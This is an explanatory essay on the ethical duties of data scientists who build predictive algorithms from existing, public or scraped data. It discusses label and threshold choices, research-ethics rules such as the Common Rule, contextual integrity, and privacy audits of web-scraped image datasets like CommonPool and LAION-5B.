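# Ethical obligations of data scientists who build algorithms from existing data: bias, fairness and accountability

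## What does it mean to build an algorithm without collecting data?

A predictive algorithm is a computer program that uses recorded facts about a person or thing to estimate something not yet known. Banks use them to estimate whether an applicant will repay a loan, hospitals to estimate which patients will need more care, and courts to estimate whether a defendant will miss a hearing. Most come from machine learning, a family of methods in which a computer works out a rule from past examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The data scientists and engineers who build these algorithms (developers, for short) need many past examples but often collect none themselves. Suresh and Guttag (2019) describe the usual course of a project in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* and note that practitioners often use an existing dataset instead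 of collecting data.

Existing data are data gathered by someone else or for another purpose. Reusing them is cheap and often sensible, but the developer never met the people in the records, never asked them anything, and may not know why a clerk wrote down one thing and left out another. *Using Existing Data*, a course page for data science students, warns that work with "found data" often obscures where the data came from, and asks whether the people in them consent to the use. The ethical debate draws on research ethics, statistics, law and computer science, and much of it concerns how far developers who use existing data are accountable for what the finished algorithm does.

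### Where existing data come from

Scraped data are data that a program copies from websites, usually without anyone asking the people described. DataComp CommonPool, which a research team released in 2023, consists of 12.8 billion pairs of web images and captions. Hong, Hutson and colleagues report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) that users had downloaded it and its smaller companion sets about 2.2 million times.

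Institutions produce administrative data, such as court files, hospital bills, benefit records and voter rolls, as a by-product of their work. The textbook chapter *Data science ethics* describes how two researchers, Imai and Khanna, built a program that estimates a person's race from surname and address. They used a list of surnames from the US Census Bureau and Florida's voter registration records, which contained information people had given in order to vote.

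Companies also buy data. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, report on six months of fieldwork at an American e-commerce firm, where one of them worked as a data scientist. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sells car dealers the details of people with poor credit who want a car loan. It collects some of these details on its own websites and buys others from third parties, which provide credit scores as rough ranges. A business analyst there told them, "Never realistic, but we pay money, and we have this data."

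Published benchmarks are datasets that researchers post for anyone to test methods on. German Credit, which contains 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975, is still in use. *Representation Fidelity* (2026) builds on it and cites a survey in which it ranked third among the datasets of fairness research. That survey, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) by Fabris and colleagues, also reports that the popular release had the "foreign worker" field coded backwards, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. The UCI Machine Learning Repository released a corrected version, *South German Credit*, in 2019, 25 years after the faulty one. For years after that, researchers continued to extract applicants' sex from another miscoded field.

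### From a city's files to a score

In a hypothetical case, a city runs a fund that lends residents small sums for emergencies such as a broken boiler. Its managers give a developer five years of files and ask for a program that warns loan officers which new applicants are unlikely to repay. The developer cannot add a question to the old application form or call the people who filled it in.

The city wants to know who is a bad risk, but its files don't record that directly, so the developer has to choose a recorded outcome to stand for it. This outcome is the label, which the program learns to predict. A prediction is the program's estimate of the label for someone whose outcome is still unknown. The label could be any payment more than 30 days late, or a loan the city wrote off. A woman who paid late twice and then cleared her debt is a bad risk by the first definition but not by the second.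 *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives nearly the same example, in which a bank wants to predict "creditworthiness" and uses the probability of a missed payment instead.

At CarCorp, the label the team predicted ended up far from the original aim. Managers wanted leads of better "quality", which the team took to mean customers a dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. The scores came in overlapping ranges, and people in the office believed that anyone above 500 had a much better chance of being financed, so the team settled on predicting whether a person's score was above 500. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies, where a proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for another. The models did little better than a coin flip, and the company halted the project. The data required none of these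 substitutions, although gaps in it prompted most of them.

Choosing a label by trial and error seems to be ordinary practice. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare about how they choose a label. They tried one candidate, looked at the result and tried another. They weighed validity (whether the label captures what they care about) against how well they could predict the label, how simple it was, whether it would work in other places, and what resources it would require. They compromised on validity more readily than on predictive performance. One would not proceed with a project that scored below 0.7 on a standard scale of predictive performance, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. None of them had a comparable number for validity, which is harder to express as a single score.

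The developer next chooses the features, the recorded facts from which the program makes its prediction, such as income, employment, earlier loans, age and postcode. This choice can change who looks risky. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that one person can rank above another on one set of features and below on a different set. If the developer uses income alone, an applicant in the city's files with a low income and no late payments looks worse than a better-paid neighbour with two, but the same applicant may look better once repayment history is included. Some of these choices are moral. American credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and Mitchell and colleagues treat this more as a judgement about how one ought to evaluate a person than as a matter of accuracy. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021),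 a machine learning textbook, cautions that institutions collect much of their data about people ad hoc, without clear principles of measurement, so a developer who uses "employment status" without checking it is relying on whatever the clerks took the term to mean.

Even in training, the step that sounds most mechanical, the developer chooses the kind of rule and the measure of success. The developer splits the files in two. The computer adjusts its rule on one part, the training set, until the predictions fit the known outcomes reasonably well. The developer then tries the rule on the other part, the test set, which the computer has not used. As Passi and Barocas describe, this test cannot reveal labels that are wrong in the same way in both parts. Suppose the fund's clerks entered cash payments a month late. The program would then flag people who pay in cash, the test set would appear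 to confirm the pattern, and the measured accuracy would be excellent. Someone would have to ask how the clerks worked to discover the error.

The trained program gives each new applicant a probability of default, and somebody must choose the threshold above which an applicant is flagged. A false positive is a flagged applicant who would have repaid, and a false negative is an unflagged applicant who defaults. Lowering the threshold produces fewer false negatives but more false positives, so the right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is. *German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994) includes a table of costs that counts accepting a bad customer as five times worse than turning away a good one.

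The arithmetic is short. Let a wrongly approved loan be *c* times as bad as a wrong refusal, and let *p* be an applicant's probability of default. Approval then has an expected cost of *c* × *p*, and refusal of 1 − *p*. Refusal is the cheaper course when *cp* > 1 − *p*, which is to say when *p* > 1/(1 + *c*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. At Hofmann's five to one, it falls to one in six, or about 17%. For 1,000 applicants to the city's fund, of whom 150 would default, the results might look like this:

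| | Threshold 50% | Threshold 17% |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 60 | 300 |
| False positives | 20 | 200 |
| False negatives | 110 | 50 |

Both columns use the same program and files, but they weigh the harm of a bad debt against the harm of a cold house differently. A ratio that suits a commercial bank may not suit a fund set up to repair boilers. A developer who keeps the software's default setting has also chosen a ratio, perhaps without noticing.

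Finally, the developer hands over a score and a loan officer decides. In *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) base a theory of responsibility on this division of roles. They argue that a prediction harms nobody until someone acts on it, so fairness is a property of the whole decision system, and the decision-maker is responsible for the decisions. In their account, the person who made the model must still provide a meaningful and robust prediction, along with all the information the decision-maker needs to attend to fairness. For the city, that would include which label the score predicts, how old the files are, who is missing from them, and how many errors to expect at each threshold. However, one participant in the interview study *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) observed that developers can attach every caution they like but have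 very little control over whether users respect them.

### The people in the records and the people the score is about

Two groups have a stake in the city's project. The data subjects are the residents whose applications fill the five years of files. The model subjects are the people the finished program makes predictions about, in this case everyone who applies from now on. The second term comes from Khan and Hanna (2022), in *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, and Hong and colleagues illustrate it with a job applicant whose application a model screens. Other works make the same distinction with different terms. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) uses "decision-subjects", and *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) uses "data subjectees", which it calls unwieldy. Someone who borrowed in the past and applies again belongs to both groups, but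 many people belong to only one.

The distinction matters because a developer can wrong one group without wronging the other. Data subjects have given an institution information about themselves, or had it recorded about them. Their claims are chiefly to privacy and respect, so their debts should not leak and nobody should use their records in ways they would have good reason to object to. Model subjects may have no data in the files. They have a claim to fair and competent treatment, which means that predictions are good enough for the city's use of them and that the city imposes no burden it cannot justify. *Data science ethics* reprints a draft oath for data scientists from a 2018 report of the US National Academies. The oath has a separate clause for each group: data scientists promise to respect the privacy of "my data subjects", and they acknowledge that their work may lead to inequality,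 poverty and "disparities due to algorithmic bias".

Helping one group does not automatically help the other, and can harm it. If the developer strips names and addresses from the files, past borrowers are safer, but this does nothing for future applicants. If the developer asks the city for borrowers' ethnicity to check whether the algorithm makes more errors for some ethnic groups, future applicants may benefit, but past borrowers lose more privacy.

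### Bias, fairness and accountability

"Bias" has at least two meanings in this debate, and people use both without distinguishing them. Suresh and Guttag complain that "biased data" covers too many problems to help anyone fix them. Mitchell and colleagues use statistical bias to mean a systematic mismatch between the data used to build a model and the world as it currently is. Their lending example is a repayment record that includes only bank loans. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more from informal lenders, so such a record understates how reliably their members repay.

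In everyday speech, bias means unfair disadvantage to a group. This can happen without any statistical error. Suppose employers in one district long refused to hire members of a minority, and residents there default more often as a result. Files that show this are accurate, but a program that fits them well will steer loans away from people whom others have already treated unjustly. Mitchell and colleagues would call this societal bias. Statistical error can also occur without singling out any group. If the clerks had entered every borrower's payments late, the program would overestimate everyone's risk.

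Fairness is the standard for judging whether a disadvantage is justified. Computer scientists have proposed many numerical measures of it, some of which conflict. Mitchell and colleagues argue that each measure encodes a social goal, so no formula can settle which goal is right. People and institutions are accountable when they must explain and justify their conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, as a developer might before a city council or a court. Neither fairness nor accountability guarantees the other. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of ethics guidelines from around the world, found that they rarely define responsibility or accountability, and that some assign them to developers, others to designers, institutions or the whole industry.

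### "I only used data that was already there"

With so little agreement about who must answer for what, developers can find it appealing to argue that they only used existing data, so the ethics belongs to whoever collected it. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) draws on 57 interviews with AI practitioners, conducted in 2021 and 2023. When asked about responsibility for harm to society, the interviewees most often placed it on the data. One said that a computer is only as biased as what people put into it. The sample came from LinkedIn and does not represent the profession, but it shows that some practitioners do hold versions of this view.

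For data subjects, the position holds that any harm to privacy has already happened. The researchers who published the profiles of some 68,000 users of the dating site OkCupid in 2016 defended themselves this way, writing that the data "are or were already publicly available". Zimmer (2016), criticizing the release in *Wired Editorial*, called that an all-too-familiar refrain. For model subjects, the position holds that an algorithm passes on whatever the records contain, so a bad result is the fault of whoever kept bad records.

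There are reasons to hold the data collector responsible for both consent and data quality. The collector dealt with the people concerned, or at least could have, and so could have asked their permission. The collector also knew how the records were made, while a developer who receives a spreadsheet years later may be unable to tell a careful entry from a careless one. And if collectors and developers divide the work, it makes sense to divide the responsibility too.

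The city's developer, however, chose a label, a set of features, a measure of success and perhaps a threshold, none of which the files determined. Some developers acknowledge this, including an interviewee in *Method, Mind, and Morality* who objected, "We just can't blindly close our eyes and say 'data in, data out.'" In *Data Science as Political Action*, Green (2018) regards the related plea "I'm just an engineer" as an excuse for giving up responsibility, and cites a senior researcher who responded to criticism of a program for classifying crimes as gang-related by saying, "It's basic research".

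It is also not always clear who collected the data. LAION-5B contains about five billion pairs of images and captions from the web, and companies have trained well-known image generators on parts of it. Hong and colleagues recount that a person found their own medical records in the dataset and asked for them to be removed. One of the dataset's makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible, since the makers "are not hosting any of these images".

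## Does using public or existing data remove duties to the people in it?

Developers who argue that their data were already public have considerable support in research ethics. American rules on research with people mostly do not restrict the use of public data, and some social scientists have carefully defended that approach. The rules take this approach partly because they were developed for researchers who met their subjects in person.

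### Why research ethics centres on collection

After the Second World War, judges at Nuremberg tried doctors who had experimented on prisoners. The resulting Nuremberg Code made informed consent a condition of research, but it had no legal force in the United States. Metcalf and Crawford, in *Where are human subjects in Big Data research?* (2016), trace the change in American law to a series of scandals in the 1960s and 1970s. The most notorious was the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease progress. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. A national commission then produced the Belmont Report, a statement of principles that underlies the Common Rule, the federal policy on research with human subjects. Under the Common Rule, researchers generally need approval from an institutional review board,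 a panel that weighs the risks to subjects and checks how researchers will obtain consent.

In the medical cases, researchers harmed people in person, by giving an injection or withholding a drug. It made sense to apply the safeguard when they met, while the subject could still refuse. Statisticians and computer scientists rarely met the people in their data. They saw themselves as working on numbers and systems, and had little to do with review boards.

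The focus on collection can produce odd results. Facebook once altered the emotional tone of the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users, and a social scientist at Cornell University helped analyse the data. Cornell's review board approved his part because the dataset already existed when he joined, so he had not intervened in anyone's life. As a private company, Facebook did not need a board's approval for the experiment itself, and Metcalf and Crawford found no sign that it had sought an independent review. The study, published in 2014, caused a public outcry.

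### What the Common Rule covers

The wording now in force took effect in 2018, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026) still treats it as the governing text. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has posted a convenient copy. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a human subject is a living individual about whom a researcher either

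- obtains information through intervention or interaction, and then uses, studies or analyses it, or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Information is private if people gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is also private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them. Information is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or could readily find out.

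A developer who never meets the data subjects therefore comes under the rule only when handling identifiable private information. Hospital records with names would count, but they usually would not once someone had removed the names and other identifiers. A post meant for the public would not count either, because it is not private.

The rule can exempt secondary research, its term for work on existing data, even when that research uses identifiable private information. One exemption applies if the information is publicly available. Another applies if the researcher records the information in a form that does not readily identify the subjects, does not contact them and will not re-identify them. A project needs only one exemption, so a researcher who relies on public availability does not have to promise not to re-identify anyone.

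Some of the omissions are important for predictive algorithms. The rule exempts projects that federal agencies conduct or support to study or improve public benefit programs. It also doesn't count analysis of records by or for a criminal justice agency as research if the analysis is solely for authorised criminal justice purposes. The rule applies only to research that a federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. The city with the emergency loan fund wants a working tool and pays for it from its own budget, so its developer would probably never encounter a review board. Most of what companies build has always been outside these rules, whatever data they used, although data-protection statutes may apply to it.

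HHS's *Statement of Regulatory Priorities for Fiscal Year 2026* includes a possible revision of the Common Rule that would widen the exemptions for "certain low-risk research activities". As of September 2026, HHS had not published a proposed text, according to Gill (2026), in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects*, a newsletter article hostile to the plan.

### The case for leaving public data alone

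While HHS was preparing the 2018 wording, a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, advised it to go further than an exemption. The committee's 2014 report recommended that research using only public information not count as human-subjects research at all, even if the information identifies people, as long as those people have no reasonable expectation of privacy. Its examples included court records, home ownership records and openly published Facebook pages.

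Consent protects people from what a researcher might do to them, and someone who reads a court record does nothing to the person it names. The reader also reveals no secret, since anyone could read or buy the same record. The committee also pointed out that businesses already use such data to market products and investigate people's pasts, so these risks are part of ordinary life. On this view, a sociologist who studies the records adds very little risk and may discover something useful. The data are cheap and timely, and they cover large populations.

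Review also takes time that boards could spend on riskier work. HHS gave this reason when it introduced broad exemptions in 1981, but it later advised institutions not to let researchers decide whether their own studies were exempt. Most institutions gave that decision to their boards, which then had to look at nearly everything. The committee cited two 2011 reviews of the evidence, which found that boards were often slow and decided similar questions differently. One of them, by Abbott and Grady, found no study that had tested whether boards protect anyone.

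Overly strict protection can itself cause harm. Metcalf and Crawford, who want more oversight of data science, describe a hospital project in which doctors followed a simple checklist when inserting catheters. The project saved 1,500 lives in 18 months, yet the researchers faced penalties because they had not obtained consent from every patient and practitioner. A consent requirement can also let people block research into conduct that deserves scrutiny. Sociologists complained in 1979 that requiring landlords' consent could obstruct a study of whether they discriminated by race.

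Under the committee's proposal, researchers who use public data would still have to follow the ethical standards of their field. For existing data that include private information, the committee proposed a category of "excused" research, in which researchers would register the project and protect the data but would not wait for a board's approval.

This argument is convincing for a task like counting evictions by district from court files, but less so when a researcher joins several sources. The committee did recommend guidance on what it called the "very rare circumstance" in which linking research files released for public use could re-identify someone.

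### Why later use matters

Metcalf and Crawford argue that the risk to data subjects depends much more on what a researcher does with the data, and what else the researcher combines them with, than on whether the data were already public. They think the danger is not rare and extends beyond re-identification.

Metcalf and Crawford's main example is a 2016 study of the street artist Banksy, who keeps his real name secret. The researchers used geographic profiling, a statistical technique that investigators developed for serial crimes such as murder and rape. They examined only one suspect, a man whom a newspaper had named as Banksy. They searched electoral rolls for his former addresses and his wife's, added places where he had probably gone to school and played football, and compared all these with the locations of Banksy's works in London and Bristol. They concluded that the pattern supported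 the newspaper's claim. In an ethical note at the end, they wrote that they respected the man's privacy and had "thus only used data in the public domain". The researchers told Metcalf and Crawford that an independent ethics board had reviewed the study.

Hardly anyone would worry about a single old address on an electoral roll, but a map of a man's homes, school and football ground, drawn up to expose him, is a more serious intrusion, and it affects his wife as well. Yet the study would probably pass the usual ethical tests easily, because it used public data and involved no contact with him.

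In another example, New York's taxi commission released records of 173 million rides in 2013 with the drivers' medallion numbers disguised. Analysts soon reversed the disguise and could then work out a driver's annual income and infer a home address. One person combined the rides with celebrity blogs to track well-known actors. Another looked for drivers who stopped at Muslim prayer times and guessed which were devout. Metcalf and Crawford acknowledge that the commission had disguised the numbers badly. A better disguise would have made drivers harder to name, but the prayer stops would still have been visible as long as each driver's rides remained linked.

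Metcalf and Crawford criticized a 2015 draft of the rule, which would have removed most research on public data from review altogether. The final text made this research exempt instead. Their objection still applies because the exemption depends on where the data came from rather than what the researcher plans to do with them.

On their argument, however, a board might have to review almost everything, since harmless datasets can become harmful in combination and nobody can foresee every combination. They concede that the harms are hard to predict, and they warn against assuming the worst use of every finding. Research on creditworthiness and social networks could help a lender discriminate, but it could also help someone else detect the discrimination. So they give good reason to reject public availability as a sufficient test, but less reason to always replace it with full board review.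 Developers can at least examine which sources they plan to join, whether the result will concern named individuals, and who will receive it. The Banksy study looks bad on all three, while a count of voters by district from the same electoral rolls looks fine.

### Contextual integrity and practical obscurity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is the most influential account of what goes wrong when someone moves public information. People share information in settings that have their own norms, such as a clinic, a bank or a circle of friends. These norms govern who may pass on what kind of information about whom, to whom and on what terms. A transfer that breaks them violates privacy, even if the information was never secret. In a passage that the National Academies reproduce, Nissenbaum writes that people care most about "ensuring that it flows appropriately".

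A patient expects a doctor to show test results to a specialist but not to an employer. In the city's case, borrowers disclosed their incomes and debts so that the fund could decide whether to lend to them. Using the files to improve the fund's later decisions is at least close to that purpose. Selling them to a debt collector would be a clear breach, even if the city had first published them on its website.

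Practical obscurity is a narrower idea that applies to information anyone may see but few people will take the trouble to find. The US Supreme Court used the phrase in 1989, when journalists sought the FBI's summary of a man's criminal record. Much of what such a summary contains is open to anyone who visits the right courthouses and police stations. The Court still recognised a privacy interest in keeping the compiled version from the public, because searching through scattered files is very different from making a single request to one office. A developer who downloads ten thousand court files overnight removes the protection that this difficulty gave people, even though the files were already public.

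Information can be easy to find and still be used in ways that people did not expect. If a court puts its eviction cases on a searchable website, they are no longer obscure, but a dating service that ranked its members by eviction history would still be using them in a way few tenants or judges had in mind.

Contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms are new or disputed. Expectations of privacy online are ambiguous and changing, according to the same internet researchers' guidelines that recommend the approach. Existing norms can also be bad. For example, a norm that keeps information about tenants with their landlords may protect landlords who discriminate. Nissenbaum allows for this by holding that a new use of information can be legitimate if it serves the values and purposes of the setting better than the old practice did. A developer then has to argue about those purposes, and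 the theory helps more with framing the argument than with settling it.

### A class of students on Facebook

The research project "Tastes, Ties, and Time" downloaded the Facebook profiles of an entire class of college students once a year for four years. In September 2008 the researchers released a first batch of the data, without the students' names or the name of the college. Within days, the information scholar Michael Zimmer identified the college as Harvard. That made the students much easier to identify, especially anyone with an unusual combination of home region and major.

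The researchers replied that they had not accessed anything "not otherwise available on Facebook". They compared their work to sitting in a public square and taking notes on what people did. The comparison has some merit, since sociologists do watch people in public without asking, and the students had chosen to post their tastes and friendships where others could see them.

But the others were mostly friends and fellow students. Zimmer, in *Research Ethics in the Big Data Era*, doubts that users understood who could see their profiles or foresaw that researchers would harvest them. Facebook's settings were confusing and changed often, and the site grouped lovers, colleagues and slight acquaintances together as "friends". His 2010 article raises a more serious problem. The research assistants who collected the profiles belonged to Harvard's own Facebook network, so they may have been able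 to see profiles that students had closed to outsiders. If so, some of the data were never public in the sense the defence requires.

The release is hard to defend by the standard of contextual integrity, because information that students had shared within a college became available to any researcher who obtained the file, on terms the students did not know about. The students also lost much of their practical obscurity. A classmate might glance at a profile and forget it, but the dataset kept a lasting record of a whole class and the links between its members. That made it more intrusive than observing people in a public square.

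It is less clear how much harm this did. Zimmer argues that taking personal information out of its intended sphere and amassing it in a database is an affront to dignity, even if no student loses a job or money as a result. People who see privacy mainly as protection against concrete injury will find this too strong, because it seems to condemn much harmless social science. Even so, the researchers could have avoided much of the trouble by analysing the profiles without releasing them. Developers who hold other people's records should have a separate justification for publishing them, beyond the one for using them.

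### What researchers do and what users expect

Many researchers seem to assume that using public data raises no further ethical questions. Hosseini, Wieczorek and Gordijn (2022), in *Ethical Issues in Social Science Research Employing Big Data*, cite a 2021 review by Stommel and de Rijke, which they describe as covering 132 studies that used big data. Of these, 64% did not discuss ethical issues, mostly on the grounds that the data were public. The sample is too small to represent data science as a whole, and researchers may consider ethics without writing about it, but the finding suggests that journals were willing to publish such work without an ethical discussion.

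In 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes published a survey of 268 Twitter users. Few had known that researchers could use their public tweets, and a majority thought researchers should not do so without consent. Their answers varied with the study's topic, who was conducting it and how the results would appear. Sarah Gilbert, Jessica Vitak and Katie Shilton reported a similar pattern in 2021, after asking American Facebook users to judge short descriptions of hypothetical studies. The users' comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the study's purpose and whether people knew their data was being collected.

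Discomfort does not prove that a study is wrong, and people may object to research that benefits them. But the case for exemption assumes that people who post in public have no reasonable expectation of privacy. If many of them do not know that researchers collect their posts, it is hard to argue that they have accepted it. The surveys also fit contextual integrity better than a simple public/private division, since people may accept the use of a post in one study and not in another.

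### When nobody can ask for consent

Even a conscientious developer often cannot ask the people in a dataset for permission. Ferretti, Ienca and colleagues (2020), in *Big Data, Biomedical Research, and Ethics Review*, note that large repositories hold data on too many people for researchers to contact them all again whenever the purpose changes. They examined 49 guidance documents on the ethics of health-related big data. The most common recommendation, which appeared in 63% of them, was that review boards should make sure researchers adequately inform data subjects when seeking consent. That recommendation is little help to a developer who cannot reach the data subjects. Most of the recommendations named a principle, such as privacy, without specifying who should uphold it or how.

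The Common Rule's conditions for waiving consent are more practical, and developers the rule doesn't cover can use them too. As the Congressional Research Service summarises them, a board may waive consent if the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver will not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research is not practicable without the waiver. The city's loan files probably meet the last condition. Some borrowers will have moved, and those who defaulted may be the least likely to answer a letter asking for consent. A program trained only on people who replied would learn from unusually reliable borrowers. The city could still, with little effort, announce the project publicly and let past borrowers object.

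The risk to borrowers depends partly on how much data the developer takes. Metcalf and Crawford advise data scientists to use only the data they need, and they follow this advice by leaving the suspected Banksy's name out of their article. The city's developer needs payment dates and loan amounts, but not names or a clerk's notes about somebody's illness. Removing names isn't enough, because other researchers have re-identified people from postal codes, web searches and film ratings. The developer should also limit who can open the files and delete them when the work is done.

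Research on existing data can also harm people who are not in the data. An employer who believed the guess about devout taxi drivers, for example, could mistreat Muslim drivers whose rides were never recorded in it. Hosseini and colleagues warn that findings from big data can reinforce stereotypes or be used to justify discriminatory policies. Review boards are poorly placed to prevent this because, under the text that HHS publishes, they should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research. This rule keeps boards from vetoing research because they dislike its political implications, but it may also lead them to overlook harm to the model subjects. Carpenter and Dittrich, whom Zimmer cites, propose that reviewers ask whether research could harm people, instead of whether it has human subjects in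 the traditional sense.

A developer can ask for such a review even when no rule requires it. After the outcry over its experiment, Facebook set up an internal process to review later ones, and some writers have proposed company panels that include outsiders. Reviews may achieve only modest results, since the Banksy study passed one and Ferretti and colleagues describe boards as uncertain how to judge big data projects. But a review still requires the developer to explain the planned use to someone who has no stake in it. The Common Rule requires boards to have at least five members, including one whose main concerns are not scientific and one with no other tie to the institution. A city could assemble a similar panel in a few weeks and include someone who has borrowed from the fund.

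## What does a developer take on by using a scraped dataset?

When Hong and colleagues planned their audit of DataComp CommonPool, a large collection of captioned web images, their university's review board did not consider the audit human subjects research, because the data came from the web. The auditors found images of passports, credit cards, and an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with a caption that gave the child's full name and condition. A developer who downloads the dataset also downloads images like these, probably without knowing it.

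### What the auditors found in CommonPool

CommonPool's makers used snapshots from 2014 to 2022 in Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. They extracted each image's address and its alt-text, a short description that website owners add for people who cannot see the picture, and used the alt-text as the caption. They managed to download 16.8 billion images. Software then removed images it classed as unsafe and any that appeared in standard tests for image models, leaving 12.8 billion image-caption pairs. Another program marked the position of each face it detected so that users could blur it. In their datasheet, a document that describes a dataset for its users, the makers warned that CommonPool was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data.

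In April 2025 the auditors downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million pairs, or one in a thousand. That was still too many to check by hand, so they used software to read any text in the images and flag possible personal details, such as names and card numbers. The software often mistook random digits for account numbers, so they checked flagged images by eye and counted only what they could confirm. What they confirmed included credit cards with their security codes, driver's licences, US social security numbers and birth certificates.

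A search for résumés, using terms such as "curriculum vitae", produced 3,634 images that the auditors could open, of which 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The auditors then looked for each person online and accepted a match only if a public profile or news article shared at least three details with the résumé, such as job title, city and graduation year. They matched 168. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, which implies about 168,000 such résumés in the full dataset, or between 136,000 and 200,000 allowing for chance. Most of the résumés gave contact details, and some gave a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. People had posted these documents to find work, so using them to train image software violates contextual integrity even if anyone can open the page.

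To test the blurring, the auditors ran a second face detector, made by Amazon, on 100,000 random images. It detected a face in 1,445 images where CommonPool's tool had found none, and the auditors saw a real human face in 854 of those. CommonPool's tool had found faces in about 25,000 of the 100,000 images, so it missed only a few per cent, but that still implies about 109 million images with missed faces in the whole dataset, with a range of 100 to 119 million. Most of the missed faces were small and might be hard to recognise. Fifty-two came with a name, and 48 clearly belonged to young children.

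These ranges account only for sampling error. The true totals are probably higher, because the auditors focused on English text and left out job seekers they could not find online. A random sample is also much better at measuring common things than at ruling out rare ones. If the dataset contains *k* images of some kind, the chance that a one-in-a-thousand sample misses them all is 0.999^*k*, which is 37% when *k* is 1,000.

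Finding a document in the dataset also does not show how it got onto the web. The auditors traced one social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, although CommonPool had picked up the picture from a different site. They did not show that any model trained on CommonPool would reproduce such a document, but the risk is real, since other researchers have made image generators produce near-copies of more than a thousand training pictures.

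### The developer's own computer does the scraping

CommonPool's makers released a table listing each image's address, caption and some technical details, along with a program that visits the addresses and saves the images. Anyone who "downloads the dataset" is therefore running a crawler that makes new copies of images from the web. LAION-5B works the same way. LAION, the German nonprofit that made it, again defended itself in *Safety Review for LAION 5B* (2023) by pointing out that it offers only links. Even if that defence works for the people who publish the links, it does not work for the developer, who collects data by copying the images, even though someone else drew up the list.

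Websites also change after the makers compile the table. Every image was available in March 2023, but two years later the auditors could not fetch 21.4% of their sample. In about a fifth of these failures the site refused permission, and some of the refused images opened normally in a browser, which suggests that the site was blocking crawlers. Another site, which may account for 50 million images in the full dataset, now has a login page. The captions stay in the table whatever happens to the images. An old address can also lead to a different image from the one the makers saw, so an attacker could plant false training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) notes this danger in LAION's datasets.

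### Opt-outs and robots.txt

A website's owner can post a file named robots.txt listing the parts of the site crawlers should not visit. Although the file is not legally enforceable, Common Crawl obeys it. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, but many sites did not begin to exclude AI crawlers until 2023. At the time of the audit, the program that fetches the images did not check each site's current robots.txt. It did look for a tag on each image, so an owner who had already excluded crawlers from a whole site would also have had to tag every image on it.

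Hong and colleagues recommend that developers obey a site's site-wide robots.txt file as it stands on the day of the download. That would be an improvement, but robots.txt records what the site's owner wants, and the owner of an image-hosting site may let crawlers access pictures of strangers' passports.

Opt-outs leave it to the person in the picture to request removal. Hugging Face, which hosts the CommonPool table, works with a service that lets people search for their own data and remove it, but few will think of searching a dataset they have never heard of. LAION's makers pointed people to a similar search page, now offline, which a stranger could also have used to look for pictures of someone else. A successful request only removes a row from the table. Copies that developers have already made remain, as does the same picture at any other address, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared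 on several image-hosting sites.

### Licences and the Tinder photographs

CommonPool's makers say they intended it for academic research and do not condone its use in deployed models. Yet they released the table under a Creative Commons licence that permits commercial use. The licence covers only the table, not the pictures. LAION-5B's makers likewise advised against using it in deployed systems without careful investigation, but companies used it to build image generators including Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen.

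A much smaller case shows that a permissive licence doesn't settle whether a developer should use a dataset. In 2017 the programmer Stuart Colianni copied 40,000 profile pictures from the dating app Tinder and posted them on Kaggle, a data science site, as "People of Tinder". He wanted to train software to tell male faces from female ones. According to Naked Security's *Tinder orders researcher to remove dataset of 40,000 profile pictures*, he released the collection into the public domain and took it down when Tinder told him to, but left his scraping script online. HuffPost reported that the collection had been downloaded about 300 times.

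Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, uses the case to ask students whether Colianni could "wash" the dataset with his licence, and what the 300 downloaders had to verify. Chiodo leaves legal liability to the courts. The licence does little to excuse the downloaders morally, because Colianni could give up his own rights in the collection but not the claims of people who had posted their pictures to find a date. The downloaders could also see the problem without investigating, since the source was in the dataset's title.

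### After a withdrawal

In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008 (404 Media, 2023). LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version eight months later. *Releasing Re-LAION-5B* (LAION, 2024) explains that child-protection organisations supplied hashes, short codes computed from known illegal images. LAION compared these with codes for its own images and removed 2,236 links without anyone having to open them. Many of the links were probably dead already. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new table and delete the rows missing from the new one. The comparison does not reveal which links were illegal, because LAION also removed tens of millions of other rows.

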